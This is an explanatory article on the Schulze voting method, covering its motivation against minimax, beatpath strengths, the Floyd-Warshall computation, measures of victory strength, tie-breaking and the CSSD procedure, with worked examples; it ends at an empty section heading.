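# The Schulze method: how it works, whether it resists clones, and who uses it

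## What problem was the Schulze method designed to solve?

The Schulze method is a voting rule that picks one winner from ballots on which voters rank the candidates. Markus Schulze proposed it in 1997. It is a Condorcet method, which means that it elects the candidate who beats each of the others head to head, if there is one. Condorcet methods differ in how they choose a winner when there is no such candidate because the majorities form a cycle, for example when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Theorists long favoured a simple rule called minimax for these cases. Schulze wanted a rule that stayed close to minimax but was not open to three criticisms that other theorists had made of it.

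"Candidate" covers anything that voters can choose: a person, a proposal, an option in a referendum.

### Ranked ballots and head-to-head counts

On a ranked ballot, voters put the candidates in order of preference. In *The Schulze Method of Voting*, Schulze (2018) lets voters give several candidates the same rank or leave some out. Omitted candidates count as tied with one another and below every ranked candidate. Only the order matters, so ranking three candidates 1, 5 and 40 has the same effect as ranking them 1, 2 and 3.

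The counters use these rankings to work out, for each pair of candidates, how many voters prefer each candidate to the other. This comparison, with its two numbers, is called a link. Voters don't have to vote again for each pair, because a full ranking shows which candidate they prefer in every pair.

Suppose nine voters choose among A, B and C. Four rank them A, B, C. Three rank them C, B, A, and the last two rank them B, C, A. On first preferences, A leads with four and B comes last with two. Head to head, though, B beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 6 to 3. That makes B the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. The usual argument for electing such a candidate, given in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024), is that if anyone else wins, a majority of voters prefer the same rival to the winner and could overturn the result by acting together.

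### When majorities run in a circle

Three voters are enough to make the Condorcet winner disappear.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each candidate loses to another by 2 to 1, so whoever wins, two of the three voters prefer the same other candidate. This is a majority cycle, and it arises even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

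Condorcet knew about the problem, and scholars have since catalogued dozens of rules that elect the Condorcet winner when there is one and choose the winner some other way when there is not, according to *Condorcet-Consistent Choice*. *The Marquis de Condorcet*, a help page of the polling website Condorcet Internet Voting Service (CIVS), reports that cycles involving the top candidate do not seem to happen often, and that the choice of rule usually makes no difference to who wins. An organisation therefore seldom needs a rule for cycles, but it has to settle on one beforehand, because once the ballots are in everyone can see which rule favours whom.

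### The Smith set and the Schwartz set

A cycle may include only some of the candidates. If a fourth candidate, D, is added to the three ballots above and all three voters rank D last, A, B and C still form a cycle, but each of them beats D by 3 to 0, so there is little reason to elect D.

The Smith set makes this idea precise. It is the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group. In this election, it is A, B and C. No smaller group qualifies, because each of the three loses to one of the other two. When a Condorcet winner exists, the Smith set contains only that candidate.

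The Schwartz set is a slightly stricter version of the Smith set, and the two differ only when some pair of candidates ties. A candidate belongs to the Schwartz set if they have a chain of victories to every candidate who has one to them. Suppose two voters rank A, C, B, one ranks C, B, A and one ranks B, A, C. Then A beats C by 3 to 1, C beats B by 3 to 1, and A and B tie at 2 to 2. The Smith set has to include all three candidates, because A does not beat B and B does not beat C. The Schwartz set contains only A, who beats C and has a chain of victories to B through C. C beats only B, and B beats no one, so neither has a chain of victories back to A.

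Exact ties between two candidates hardly ever occur in a national election, so the two sets almost always coincide. Ossipoff (2013) points out in *Norman Petry and I (Ossipoff) recommended CSSD* that ties are common enough in clubs and committees, which have few voters, for the stricter set to exclude candidates whom the Smith set includes.

### Minimax, the popular older answer

Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. It is associated with Paul Simpson, who published on it in 1969, and Gerald Kramer, who did so in 1977. If 24 of 60 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, 21 rank them B, C, A, and 15 rank them C, A, B, then A beats B by 39 to 21, B beats C by 45 to 15, and C beats A by 36 to 24.

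| Link | Votes |
|---|---|
| A beats B | 39 to 21 |
| B beats C | 45 to 15 |
| C beats A | 36 to 24 |

Each candidate has exactly one defeat, and A's is the narrowest, so A wins. Removing defeats, starting with the weakest, until some candidate has none left gives the same result. Here, the first defeat removed is A's loss to C, which leaves A undefeated.

In a cycle, a majority prefers another candidate to whoever wins, so the rule has to overrule some majority. Ossipoff (2000), in *New Condorcet versions, & a classification for them*, argues that the rule should therefore overrule as few voters as possible, which means setting aside the defeat with the fewest votes behind it. Schulze explains minimax's long popularity in much the same way.

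Some people also credit the rule to Condorcet himself, though the evidence is weak. Michael Ossipoff, a voting-reform advocate who took part in the discussions that led to the Schulze method, did so in 2013. He had been more careful in the 2000 message, writing that Condorcet left the details so vague that his proposals describe a class of methods.

### Three complaints

Schulze lists three objections that had damaged minimax's standing. J. H. Smith complained in 1973 that minimax does not always choose from the top group of candidates, now called the Smith set. Nicolaus Tideman complained in 1987 that it can be manipulated by nominating many similar candidates, or clones. Donald Saari rejected it in 1994 because it can elect the same candidate even after every ballot is reversed.

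A single election with fifteen voters is enough to show all of them.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | B, C, A, D |
| 3 | C, A, B, D |
| 2 | D, A, B, C |
| 2 | D, B, C, A |
| 2 | D, C, A, B |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time by 10 to 5. D loses to each of them by 9 to 6. Minimax compares only the candidates' worst defeats, and 9 to 6 is a milder defeat than 10 to 5, so it elects D.

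Smith's objection applies here because D is outside the Smith set, which is A, B and C. D loses to every other candidate, and nine of the fifteen voters rank D last. A defender of minimax can correctly reply that electing D overrules no more than nine voters on any one comparison, whereas electing A overrules the ten who prefer C. But electing D overrules the same nine voters in all three comparisons, and they lose only because they disagree about which of A, B and C should win.

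To see Tideman's objection, suppose that A and D are the only candidates and A wins by 9 votes to 6. Then B and C enter, and they resemble A so closely that every voter ranks the three of them next to one another. D now wins, even though no voter has changed their mind about D. This can happen only if the voters' rankings of A, B and C produce a majority cycle, with majorities larger than the one against D. If one of the three had beaten the other two, that candidate would also have beaten D and won. The problem is therefore narrower than vote splitting under first-past-the-post, but it is hard to justify in a rule meant to respect majorities.

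Saari's test is to reverse all fifteen ballots. Every victory turns into a defeat, so D now beats each of the others by 9 to 6 and is the Condorcet winner. Minimax elects D again. If one reads the reversed ballots as a vote on who is worst, then the rule has named the same candidate as the best and the worst. Schulze and Smith, in *Schulze's beatpath voting method*, count the election of a candidate who loses to everyone among minimax's most embarrassing faults. (This is Warren Smith, not the J. H. Smith of the Smith set.)

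### Why the obvious repair was not enough

The simplest remedy is to find the Smith set, eliminate every candidate outside it, and apply minimax to those who remain. This removes D in the fifteen-voter election. Schulze and Smith call this repair "rather ugly" and, more seriously, it does not solve the problem with clones.

The sixty-voter election that A won shows why. Suppose three near-copies, A1, A2 and A3, replace A, and every voter ranks them where A used to be. Within each block of like-minded voters, a third rank them A1, A2, A3, a third A2, A3, A1 and a third A3, A1, A2. A1 then beats A2, A2 beats A3 and A3 beats A1, each by 40 to 20. Each copy still beats B by 39 to 21 and loses to C by 36 to 24, as A did. All five candidates are now in the Smith set, because the A's beat B, B beats C and C beats the A's, so restricting the contest to that set removes nobody. But the worst defeat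 of each A has grown to 40 to 20, while B's worst is still 39 to 21. B therefore wins by a difference of one vote, although A would have won without the copies.

Tideman's own rule, ranked pairs, already met all three complaints. It accepts majority victories from the strongest to the weakest and skips any that would complete a cycle. According to Schulze and Smith, it was the only known rule in 1997 that elected Condorcet winners, resisted clones, passed the reversal test and had two other properties Schulze wanted: extra support never hurts a winner, and when a majority prefers every member of some group to everyone outside it, the winner comes from that group. Schulze objected that the ranked pairs winner's worst defeat is often very heavy. He wanted a rule with the same guarantees whose winners, like those of minimax, had lighter worst defeats.

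The complaints against minimax explain only part of the Schulze method's design, because ranked pairs already addresses them. The case for a new rule also depends on the belief that the size of the winner's worst defeat matters, and voters need not share that belief.

Schulze achieved that aim. Schulze and Smith cite a 2009 doctoral thesis by Barry Wright, in which the Schulze method and minimax chose the same winner in every election with three candidates, in 99.7% of those with four and in 98.9% of those with seven. The elections were randomly simulated, and both methods always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one, so the figures are weaker evidence of how often the methods agree when there is a cycle. They do show that the faults of minimax would rarely change a result.

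### From a mailing list to a journal, under several names

People interested in the mathematics of elections first discussed Schulze's method publicly in 1997 and 1998, on the Election-Methods mailing list. The earliest message that Schulze cites dates from 3 October 1997. By the following summer, another participant, Norman Petry, was writing to the list under the heading "Tideman vs. Schulze". *A New Monotonic and Clone-Independent Single-Winner Election Method* (Schulze 2003), published in *Voting Matters*, a periodical on preferential voting, lists Petry and Ossipoff among the people promoting the method. The first full treatment in an academic journal appeared in *Social Choice and Welfare* in 2011, eight years after the Debian software project adopted the method.

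Because so many people worked on the idea, it picked up several names, two of which are still common. A beatpath is a chain of victories from one candidate to another. If A beats B and B beats C, then A has a beatpath to C. The chain is as strong as its weakest victory. The method compares the strongest beatpaths in each direction between two candidates, which is why it is called the "beatpath method" or, in CIVS's list of rules, "Beatpath Winner".

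The other name, "cloneproof Schwartz sequential dropping" or CSSD, describes a different procedure that leads to the same winner. Like minimax, it drops the weakest defeats one after another, but it drops only defeats between members of the current Schwartz set and recalculates that set from the remaining defeats after each step. In the election with three copies of A, both procedures begin by dropping the weakest defeats, the A's 36-to-24 losses to C. Minimax then drops the next weakest, B's 39-to-21 losses to the A's, which leaves B unbeaten. In CSSD, once C's wins over the A's are dropped, nobody outside the three A's beats any of them, so they alone make up the Schwartz set. B's losses to them can therefore no longer be dropped, and one of the A's will win.

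This procedure is called "cloneproof" to distinguish it from an earlier wording, plain Schwartz sequential dropping. The earlier version stops as soon as one candidate is unbeaten, while CSSD continues until no cycle remains in the Schwartz set. The two can give different results only when there are ties or defeats of equal strength.

Ossipoff preferred the dropping procedure for campaigning because he thought that comparing beatpaths lacked an obvious motivation and would be harder to get adopted. Schulze prefers the name "Schulze method" because, he says, each of the other names describes one way of working out the result and may lead readers to think it is the only way.

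## How does the method choose a winner from the ballots?

All these names refer to a rule that uses only the head-to-head counts from the ballots. For every two candidates, it compares the strongest beatpath, or path for short, in each direction.

### Paths and their strength

A path from A to B is a list of candidates that starts with A, ends with B and includes no one twice. Each candidate is linked to the next, and the path is as strong as its weakest link. If 19 voters support the first link, 13 the second and 14 the third, the path's strength is 13. Extending a path never makes it stronger, because a new link can't raise the minimum.

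Several paths usually lead from A to B, and one of them is the direct link. Schulze writes P[A,B] for the strength of the strongest:

P[A,B] = the maximum, over all paths from A to B, of the strength of the weakest link on the path.

**A defeats B if P[A,B] is greater than P[B,A], and the winners are the candidates whom nobody defeats.** There is always at least one winner, and usually only one. "Beats" refers only to the head-to-head count, so B can beat A while A defeats B through a stronger path.

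Network engineers do the same calculation to find the route with the most capacity between two computers, since a route carries no more data than its narrowest connection. Computer scientists call this route the widest path, and *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method* (2021) defines the method in terms of widest paths.

Schulze's formal definition allows a path to include links where a candidate loses to the next one. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2022), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle*, allow only victories and set the strength to zero where no chain of victories exists. The two versions produce the same defeats, because any victory counts as stronger than any tie or loss. In both versions, a Condorcet winner always wins, because they beat every other candidate directly and no chain of victories can end with a candidate nobody beats.

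### Measuring a victory

When every voter ranks every candidate without ties, it is easy to say which of two victories is stronger. Among 21 voters, a victory with 13 supporters has 8 opponents and a victory with 12 has 9, so the first is stronger on any sensible measure. Once voters tie candidates or leave some out, the measures can disagree. Schulze discusses four:

- The margin is the number of supporters minus the number of opponents.
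- The ratio is the number of supporters divided by the number of opponents.
- Winning votes puts the victory with more supporters first, and looks at opponents only if the supporters are equal.
- Losing votes puts the victory with fewer opponents first, and looks at supporters only if the opponents are equal.

The choice can decide an election. Suppose five voters rank A > B > C, four rank B > C > A, three rank C > A > B, and three rank only B.

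| Link | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 8 to 7 | 1 |
| B beats C | 12 to 3 | 9 |
| C beats A | 7 to 5 | 2 |

When strength is measured by winning votes, A's direct link to B has a strength of 8. B's path back through C has a strength of 7, because seven voters prefer C to A. A therefore defeats B and also defeats C, by 8 to 7, so A wins the election. When strength is measured by margins, A's link to B has a strength of 1 and B's path back has a strength of 2, so B defeats A. B also defeats C, by 9 to 1, and so wins the election. B also wins when strength is measured by ratio or by losing votes.

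Schulze calls the margin and the ratio the most intuitive measures, but the method's definition leaves the choice open. An organisation that lets voters leave candidates unranked therefore has to name a measure in its rules.

### An election with 21 voters

In Schulze's first example, each of the 21 voters ranks all four candidates, so the measures put the links in the same order and the number of supporters is enough to describe a link.

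| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 8 | A, C, D, B |
| 2 | B, A, D, C |
| 4 | C, D, B, A |
| 4 | D, B, A, C |
| 3 | D, C, B, A |

The eight voters in the first row and the four in the third prefer C to D, for a total of 12. The other nine prefer D to C. Counting every pair this way gives the head-to-head table, in which each cell shows how many voters prefer the row's candidate to the column's candidate.

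| | over A | over B | over C | over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| **B** | 13 | – | 6 | 2 |
| **C** | 7 | 15 | – | 12 |
| **D** | 11 | 19 | 9 | – |

A loses to B and D, B loses to C and D, C loses to A, and D loses to C. Because every candidate loses to at least one other, there is no Condorcet winner, and the result depends on the strengths of the paths between candidates.

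With four candidates, five paths lead from D to C.

| Path | Voters behind each link | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| D, C | 9 | 9 |
| D, A, C | 11, 14 | 11 |
| D, B, C | 19, 6 | 6 |
| D, A, B, C | 11, 8, 6 | 6 |
| D, B, A, C | 19, 13, 14 | 13 |

The longest path from D to C is the strongest, so P[D,C] is 13. Any path from C to D must end with a link into D, and those links have 10, 2 and 12 supporters, so no such path can be stronger than 12. C's direct link to D has 12 supporters, so P[C,D] is 12, and D defeats C by 13 to 12.

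A and B show the same reversal. B beats A by 13 to 8, but the path from A through C to B has links of 14 and 15, so its strength is 14. Every path from B to A starts with a link out of B, and the strongest of those is the direct one, with 13. A therefore defeats B by 14 to 13.

Working through all twelve ordered pairs gives the path strengths.

| | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
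| **A** | – | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| **B** | 13 | – | 13 | 12 |
| **C** | 13 | 15 | – | 12 |
| **D** | 13 | 19 | 13 | – |

A candidate defeats a rival if the number in the candidate's row for that rival is larger than its mirror image across the diagonal. D's row contains 13, 19 and 13, and D's column contains only 12s, so D defeats all three rivals and wins. A defeats B and C, and C defeats B, so the full order is D, A, C, B.

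This order goes against two of the six head-to-head majorities, the 13 voters who prefer B to A and the 12 who prefer C to D. D wins despite losing to C by 12 to 9. This is D's worst loss, and the other three candidates each have a heavier one, so minimax would also elect D.

### Computing every path at once

Listing paths by hand soon becomes impractical. With four candidates, there are five paths for each ordered pair, but with ten there are 109,601. Schulze instead uses the Floyd-Warshall algorithm, which dates from 1962 and which programmers know best for finding the shortest routes between all points on a map. To find the strongest paths, the algorithm uses the strength of the weaker of two sections instead of adding their lengths.

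```
for each pair of different candidates x, y:
    P[x,y] = strength of the link from x to y

for each candidate k:
    for each candidate x other than k:
        for each candidate y other than x and k:
            P[x,y] = max( P[x,y], min( P[x,k], P[k,y] ) )

for each candidate x:
    x wins if there is no y with P[y,x] > P[x,y]
```

The table starts with the direct links. The outer loop then takes the candidates one at a time as a possible stopover, k. For every pair of other candidates, x and y, the program checks whether the path from x to y through k is stronger than the best path it has found so far. In the 21-voter election, with the candidates in alphabetical order, the table changes as follows.

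| New stopover | Changes to the table |
|---|---|
| A | B to C rises from 6 to 13, B to D from 2 to 10, D to C from 9 to 11 |
| B | C to A rises from 7 to 13, D to A from 11 to 13, D to C from 11 to 13 |
| C | A to B rises from 8 to 14, A to D from 10 to 12, B to D from 10 to 12 |
| D | none |

The program builds the path D, B, A, C in two steps. It first considers paths through A and finds one from B to C with a strength of 13. It then considers paths through B and joins the link from D to B to that path.

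One pass is enough because, after each round of the outer loop, each table entry gives the strength of the strongest path that stops only at candidates already processed as stopovers. This is true at the start, when that group is empty and the table holds only direct links. Suppose the next round adds a stopover k. The strongest path from x to y within the enlarged group either avoids k, in which case the table already has its strength, or passes through k once. If it passes through k, its sections from x to k and from k to y stop only at earlier members of the group, so the table already has their best strengths, and the weaker one gives the strength of the whole path. If the two best sections share a candidate, cutting out the loop between the two visits leaves a proper path that is at least as strong. After the last round, the group includes every candidate, so the table gives the strength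 of the strongest path between each pair.

This argument depends on k being in the outer loop. Hide, Kumabe and Maehara (2019), in *Incorrect implementations of the Floyd–Warshall algorithm give correct solutions after three repeats*, describe the wrong loop order as a common mistake, and Schulze emphatically warns against it. Swapping the two inner loops does no harm. But if k is in the innermost loop, the program tries all stopovers for one pair before going on to the next, and it may finish with a pair before it has found the sections it needs.

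The 21-voter election shows how this can go wrong. Suppose k is in the innermost loop and the program takes the candidates in the order D, C, A, B. The first pair is D and C. At that point the table still gives 6 for B to C and 11 for D to A, so the best the program can find for D to C is 11, and it never returns to this pair. At the end, C defeats D by 12 to 11, D defeats A, A defeats C, and all three defeat B, so the program reports no winner.

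The same faulty program gives the right table when the candidates are listed alphabetically, so a programmer who tests it only on that list could easily miss the mistake.

Hide and colleagues also showed that running the loops three times always gives the correct answer when k is innermost, and that running them twice is enough when k is in the middle. Their proof is about shortest routes, but the same reasoning applies to strongest paths. In the faulty run above, a second pass raises the strength of the D-to-C path from 11 to 13.

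Schulze's version of the program also keeps a second table, which records the last stop before the destination on each strongest path. One can use it to trace the path from D to C backward. The last stop before C is A, the last stop on the way from D to A is B, and the last stop on the way from D to B is D.

With C candidates, the three loops go through C choices for k, C − 1 for x and C − 2 for y, so the innermost line runs C(C − 1)(C − 2) times. That is 24 times for four candidates, 720 for ten and 970,200 for a hundred. The running time grows with the cube of the number of candidates, so doubling a large number of candidates multiplies it by about eight. The number of voters affects only the time needed to fill in the head-to-head table beforehand. Faster algorithms exist, but this one takes a computer only moments for a hundred candidates.

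### Checking a single defeat

Schulze describes a short two-part proof that lets anyone who doubts that D defeats C check the result without running the program or reading its code. Both parts use the same threshold, which is 13 in this case.

The first part is a path from D to C on which every link has at least 13 supporters. The path D, B, A, C qualifies because its links have 19, 13 and 14 supporters. It doesn't matter whether the path was computed or guessed.

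The second part has to rule out any path of that strength from C to D. It is enough to divide the candidates into two groups, with C in the first and D in the second, so that every link from the first group to the second has fewer than 13 supporters. Here the first group is A, B and C, and the second is D alone. The three links from the first group to D have 10, 2 and 12 supporters. Every path from C to D must use one of these links, so none can be stronger than 12.

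To find the groups, we start with C and add every candidate C reaches by a link with at least 13 supporters, which is only B. We then add every candidate B reaches by such a link, which gives us A. A's only link of that strength leads back to C, so the group stops growing. If the group had come to include D, there would have been a path from C to D with at least 13 supporters for every link, and the proposed proof would have failed.

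In this election, the same six numbers are enough to show that D defeats every rival. The path D, B, A, C passes through all three rivals, so D reaches each of them with a strength of at least 13. No link into D is stronger than 12, so no rival can reach D with a strength of more than 12. Anyone with the head-to-head table can therefore confirm by eye that D is the only winner.

In most elections, some of the rivals need a separate path and division, but each check is short. With C candidates, following a path takes at most C − 1 comparisons, and checking a division takes at most a number proportional to C squared. Counting software can print the paths and divisions with the result, so outsiders need not trust the program. They still have to check that the head-to-head table matches the ballots, because the paths and divisions don't show this.

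### What a chain of victories is supposed to show

The 13 in D's favour is the size of the smallest majority along the path D, B, A, C. Only nine voters prefer D to C. The majorities along the path have 19, 13 and 14 members, and they are different groups of voters. Only the four voters who rank the candidates in exactly that order belong to all three. Letting the path outweigh the 12 voters who prefer C to D therefore needs a justification other than the number of voters who prefer D to C.

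One justification comes from logic. *Social choice rules driven by propositional logic* (2011) treats the head-to-head counts as degrees of collective belief and assumes that a conclusion deserves at least as much belief as its weakest premise. If D is better than B, B better than A, and A better than C, then D is better than C. The weakest premise has the support of 13 voters, so the conclusion also deserves a 13, even though only nine voters hold it directly. The opposite conclusion gets no more than 12. An earlier paper, *A continuous rating method for preferential voting. The complete case* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2009), calls path strengths "indirect scores" and compares calculating them to adding to a set of statements everything that follows from them by chaining.

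This makes sense if the electorate is seen as a single person who has given inconsistent answers and wants to keep the best-supported ones. It is less persuasive for an electorate of 21 people who are each consistent but whose majority preferences may conflict.

In *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences*, Heitzig justifies the use of paths without assuming that the electorate has a consistent opinion. He treats each majority as an argument against the candidate it ranks lower. C's supporters can say that D should not win because 12 voters prefer C to D. D's supporters can reply that if 12 voters are enough to rule out a candidate, then so are the 14 who prefer A to C, the 13 who prefer B to A and the 19 who prefer D to B. Accepting the argument against D would therefore rule out everyone, including C, who faces an objection at least as strong. On this reading, the path from D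 to C shows only that C's victory over D is not a good enough reason to reject D, not that D is better than C.

Ding and colleagues make the same distinction. In their account, a chain of majorities from D to C is an argument that C does not defeat D, but not necessarily that D defeats C, because defeats need not carry over along a chain. They discuss a principle they call Majority Defeat, under which one candidate can defeat another only if a majority prefers the first to the second. Schulze's rule breaks this principle twice in the 21-voter election, when D defeats C and when A defeats B.

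*Split Cycle* (2020), which proposes a rival rule of that name, illustrates the objection with an example. One candidate beats another by a margin of 2, but the second beats a third, who beats a fourth, who beats the first, each by a margin of 4. Schulze's rule removes the first candidate from the set of winners. The paper argues that this would be hard to explain to the first candidate's supporters, since most voters with a preference between the first two prefer that candidate, and the decisive victories involve other candidates.

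A small change to the 21 ballots can reverse the result between C and D. If the two voters who rank B, A, D, C move A ahead of B and change nothing else, B's victory over A shrinks from 13–8 to 11–10, and the strongest path from D to C falls from 13 to 11. A wins this version of the election, and C now defeats D by 12 to 11, although no voter has changed how they rank C against D. *Split Cycle* regards such a reversal as unacceptable. It accepts that other candidates may affect whether a head-to-head victory counts as a defeat, but not that they may reverse which candidate defeats the other.

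On the original ballots, D wins under both the Schulze and Split Cycle rules, but the two rules treat A differently. Under both, a candidate can offset a defeat with a strong enough path back to the victor. C beats D, but D has a path of strength 13 to C. B beats A with 13 votes, but A has a path of 14 to B through C. D beats A with 11 votes, but A has a path of 12 to D. Split Cycle counts only direct defeats against a candidate, so A and D tie. Schulze's rule also counts indirect paths, and the path from D through B to A has a strength of 13. A's strongest path to D is only 12, so A loses.

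Heitzig argues for counting such paths by symmetry, since a chain of majorities that is good enough to defend a candidate should also be good enough to attack one. A critic could reply that the two uses need different levels of proof. A chain is enough to defend D because the defense only has to show that the majorities contradict each other. Removing A because of D requires claiming that the voters as a body prefer D, and the direct evidence for that is a majority of 11 to 10.

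## Does the method always give an answer, and what happens with ties?

Unlike head-to-head victories, indirect defeats never form a cycle. If A indirectly defeats B and B indirectly defeats C, then A also indirectly defeats C, so at least one candidate is always undefeated.

### Why somebody always wins

The proof rests on an inequality that holds for any three candidates:

min(P[A,B], P[B,C]) ≤ P[A,C].

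The left side is the strength of a route that follows the strongest path from A to B and then the strongest path from B to C. Cutting any loops out of this route leaves a path from A to C that is at least as strong, so P[A,C], the strength of the strongest path from A to C, can't be smaller.

Suppose A defeats B and B defeats C, but A does not defeat C. Then P[C,A] is at least P[A,C], which by the inequality is at least the smaller of P[A,B] and P[B,C]. There are two cases.

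- If P[A,B] is the smaller, or the two are equal, then P[B,C] and P[C,A] are both at least P[A,B]. Since A defeats B, both are greater than P[B,A]. Going from B to C and on to A would therefore give a stronger path from B to A than the strongest one, which is impossible.
- If P[B,C] is the smaller, then P[C,A] and P[A,B] are both at least P[B,C]. Since B defeats C, both are greater than P[C,B]. Going from C to A and on to B would then beat the strongest path from C to B, which is also impossible.

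So A must defeat C. We can therefore find a winner by starting with any candidate and repeatedly moving to someone who defeats the current one. Each new candidate defeats all the earlier ones, so the search never returns to anyone. Since there are finitely many candidates, it must stop at someone undefeated. The search also shows that each loser is defeated by at least one winner, so a sole winner defeats everyone else.

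Ties do not carry over in the same way. Suppose one voter ranks A, C, B and another ranks B, A, C. A beats C by 2 to 0, and the other two pairs tie at 1 to 1. A defeats C, but B ties with both of them because every path between A and B, and between B and C, has a strength of 1. The winners are A and B.

### When there is only one winner

A tie for first place requires at least two links of equal strength. Suppose that A and B are both undefeated, so that P[A,B] equals P[B,A], and that no two links are equally strong. The strongest path from A to B and the strongest path from B to A must then have the same weakest link, say from X to Y. Every other link on both paths is stronger, so Y can reach both A and B by paths stronger than the link from X to Y. A can't reach Y by a path that strong, because continuing from Y to B would then give A a stronger path to B than its strongest one. Y therefore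 defeats A, which contradicts the assumption that A is undefeated.

Schulze concludes that for any fixed number of candidates, the share of possible elections without a single winner shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows. He considers this essential because an election should settle a dispute and give the winner authority. If a random draw decided the result, he argues, the losing side would demand a new vote. The guarantee helps little in a committee of seven, where equal counts are common.

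When candidates tie, one more ballot is enough to make any one of them the sole winner. In one of Schulze's examples, with 23 voters, A and C tie because the strongest path from A to C and the strongest path from C to A both have a strength of 15. An extra voter who ranks A, C, D, B makes A the sole winner, and one who ranks C, D, A, B makes C the sole winner.

Even with a sole winner, lower places can remain level. Suppose the margins are as follows.

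| Link | Margin |
|---|---|
| D beats B | 11 |
| D beats A | 9 |
| A beats C | 7 |
| B beats C | 5 |
| C beats D | 3 |
| A beats B | 1 |

D defeats every other candidate and wins. A's best path to B and B's best path to A both go through C and D, and the weakest link on each is C's victory over D. The two paths are therefore equally strong, so neither A nor B defeats the other and they share second place. To separate them, Schulze ignores the shared link and compares the remaining paths. A still has a direct victory over B, but B has no path of victories back to A, so A comes second.

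### Breaking a tie for first place

Organisations can let a designated person choose among the tied winners, as Debian does, or draw lots. Drawing lots favours a side with several near-identical candidates in the tie, so Schulze designed a longer procedure that keeps the method's resistance to clones. It puts all the links in strict order and then runs the usual count, which then always produces a single winner.

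1. Shuffle the ballots. If the chair has a casting vote, put the chair's ballot first.
2. Keep links of different strengths in their existing order. If equally strong links start from the same candidate, run the method among the candidates they lead to, and treat the link to the lower-placed one as stronger. If they end at the same candidate, run it among the candidates they start from, and treat the link from the higher-placed one as stronger.
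3. Go through the shuffled ballots to order any links that are still equal. A link that the voter agrees with goes ahead of one on which the voter is neutral or disagrees, and a neutral one goes ahead of one the voter disagrees with. If the ballots run out, a random order of the candidates settles the rest.

An election with 19 voters needs only the second step.

| Link | Votes |
|---|---|
| C beats D | 14 to 5 |
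| B beats C | 13 to 6 |
| A beats C | 12 to 7 |
| D beats A | 11 to 8 |
| D beats B | 11 to 8 |
| A beats B | 10 to 9 |

A and B tie for first place because each has a path of strength 11 to the other through C and D. D's victories over A and B are equally strong, and since both start from D, they are ranked by comparing A and B directly. A beats B by 10 to 9, so D's victory over B counts as the stronger one. That makes A's path to B stronger than B's path to A, and A wins the election without a random tie-break.

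In the two-voter election above, the first ballot after the shuffle decides the winner. A wins if that ballot ranks A, C, B, and B wins if it is the other one. C can't win, because A defeats C before any tie-breaking. Chance therefore matters only where the votes don't settle the order of the links, and the random order of the candidates matters only if the shuffled ballots still leave some links equal.

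### What a blank does to the count

A voter who leaves two candidates unranked counts as neither a supporter nor an opponent of the link between them, so supporters and opponents no longer add up to the number of voters. This is why the measures of strength can disagree. If all n voters rank everyone without ties, a link with s supporters has n − s opponents and a margin of 2s − n. The margin then increases with s, so margins and winning votes put the links in the same order.

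Suppose six voters rank A over B over C, four rank B over C over A, one ranks C over A over B, and three rank only C. The last three express no preference between A and B.

| Link | Votes | Margin | Winning votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 7 to 4 | 3 | 7 |
| B beats C | 10 to 4 | 6 | 10 |
| C beats A | 8 to 6 | 2 | 8 |

With margins, A's direct link to B has a strength of 3, against 2 for B's path back through C. A also reaches C through B with a strength of 3, against 2 for C's direct link to A, so A wins. With winning votes, A's link to B has a strength of 7, against 8 for B's path back through C. B also defeats C, by 10 to 7, so B wins.

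The argument for winning votes is that the method should overrule as few voters as possible. Electing A overrules the eight voters who prefer C to A, while electing B overrules only the seven who prefer A to B. The three voters who ranked only C expressed no preference between A and B, so neither result overrules them on that question. Ossipoff's argument for setting aside the defeat with the fewest votes behind it also supports winning votes.

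Supporters of margins can answer that this counts only the disappointed voters. Electing A goes against the preferences of eight voters but matches those of six, a net loss of two. Electing B goes against seven and matches four, a net loss of three. Margins also give the same result as splitting each missing preference equally. If each of the three blanks counts as half a vote for A and half for B, A beats B by 8.5 to 5.5. With no preferences missing, both measures then elect A.

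Each measure can produce odd comparisons. Under winning votes, a victory of 8 to 7 counts as stronger than one of 7 to 0. Under margins, 3 to 0 counts as stronger than 50 to 48, although almost nobody expressed a view in the first case. The measures differ on whether voters who agree with a result should offset those it overrules. With full rankings, the choice of measure makes no difference, because everyone who isn't overruled agrees with the result.

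Schulze proves most of the method's properties without choosing a particular measure, but the model statutes at the end of his paper use margins. According to *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method*, margins are also the most common choice in the research literature.

### Counting by dropping the weakest links

CSSD, the dropping procedure that Ossipoff preferred, finds the winners without calculating any path strengths. It repeatedly restricts the field to the Schwartz set and drops the weakest victory between its members, or all of the weakest if several are equal. When no victories are left, the remaining candidates win.

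In the 21-voter election that D won, all four candidates start in the Schwartz set. The weakest victory is D's over A, by 11 to 10. Dropping it removes nobody from the set, because A still beats C, C beats D, D beats B and B beats A. The next weakest is C's victory over D, by 12 to 9. Once that is dropped, nobody beats D, and D still has a chain of victories to everyone else. The Schwartz set shrinks to D, and the count ends.

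The agreement with the comparison of paths is easier to see if we include losing links and ties. They are weaker than any victory, so they are the first to go. At the start, every candidate can then reach every other directly. If the members of a group can all reach one another by links of strength w or more, dropping the links of strength w may leave the group whole or break it up. We call a part of the group a top group if its members can still all reach one another and no remaining link enters it from outside.

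- Anyone outside the top groups loses. Somebody in a top group can still reach them, by a path stronger than w, and they have no path that strong back.
- Nobody outside a top group defeats anyone inside it. A path into the top group has a strength of at most w, and a path of at least that strength leads out.
- Comparisons within a top group don't change. A path that leaves it and comes back has a strength of at most w, so it can't be better than the paths that stay inside.

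Each round therefore removes only losers and does not change the comparisons among the remaining candidates. At the end, each top group has one member, and these members are the winners.

### The 2026 proof and what it adds

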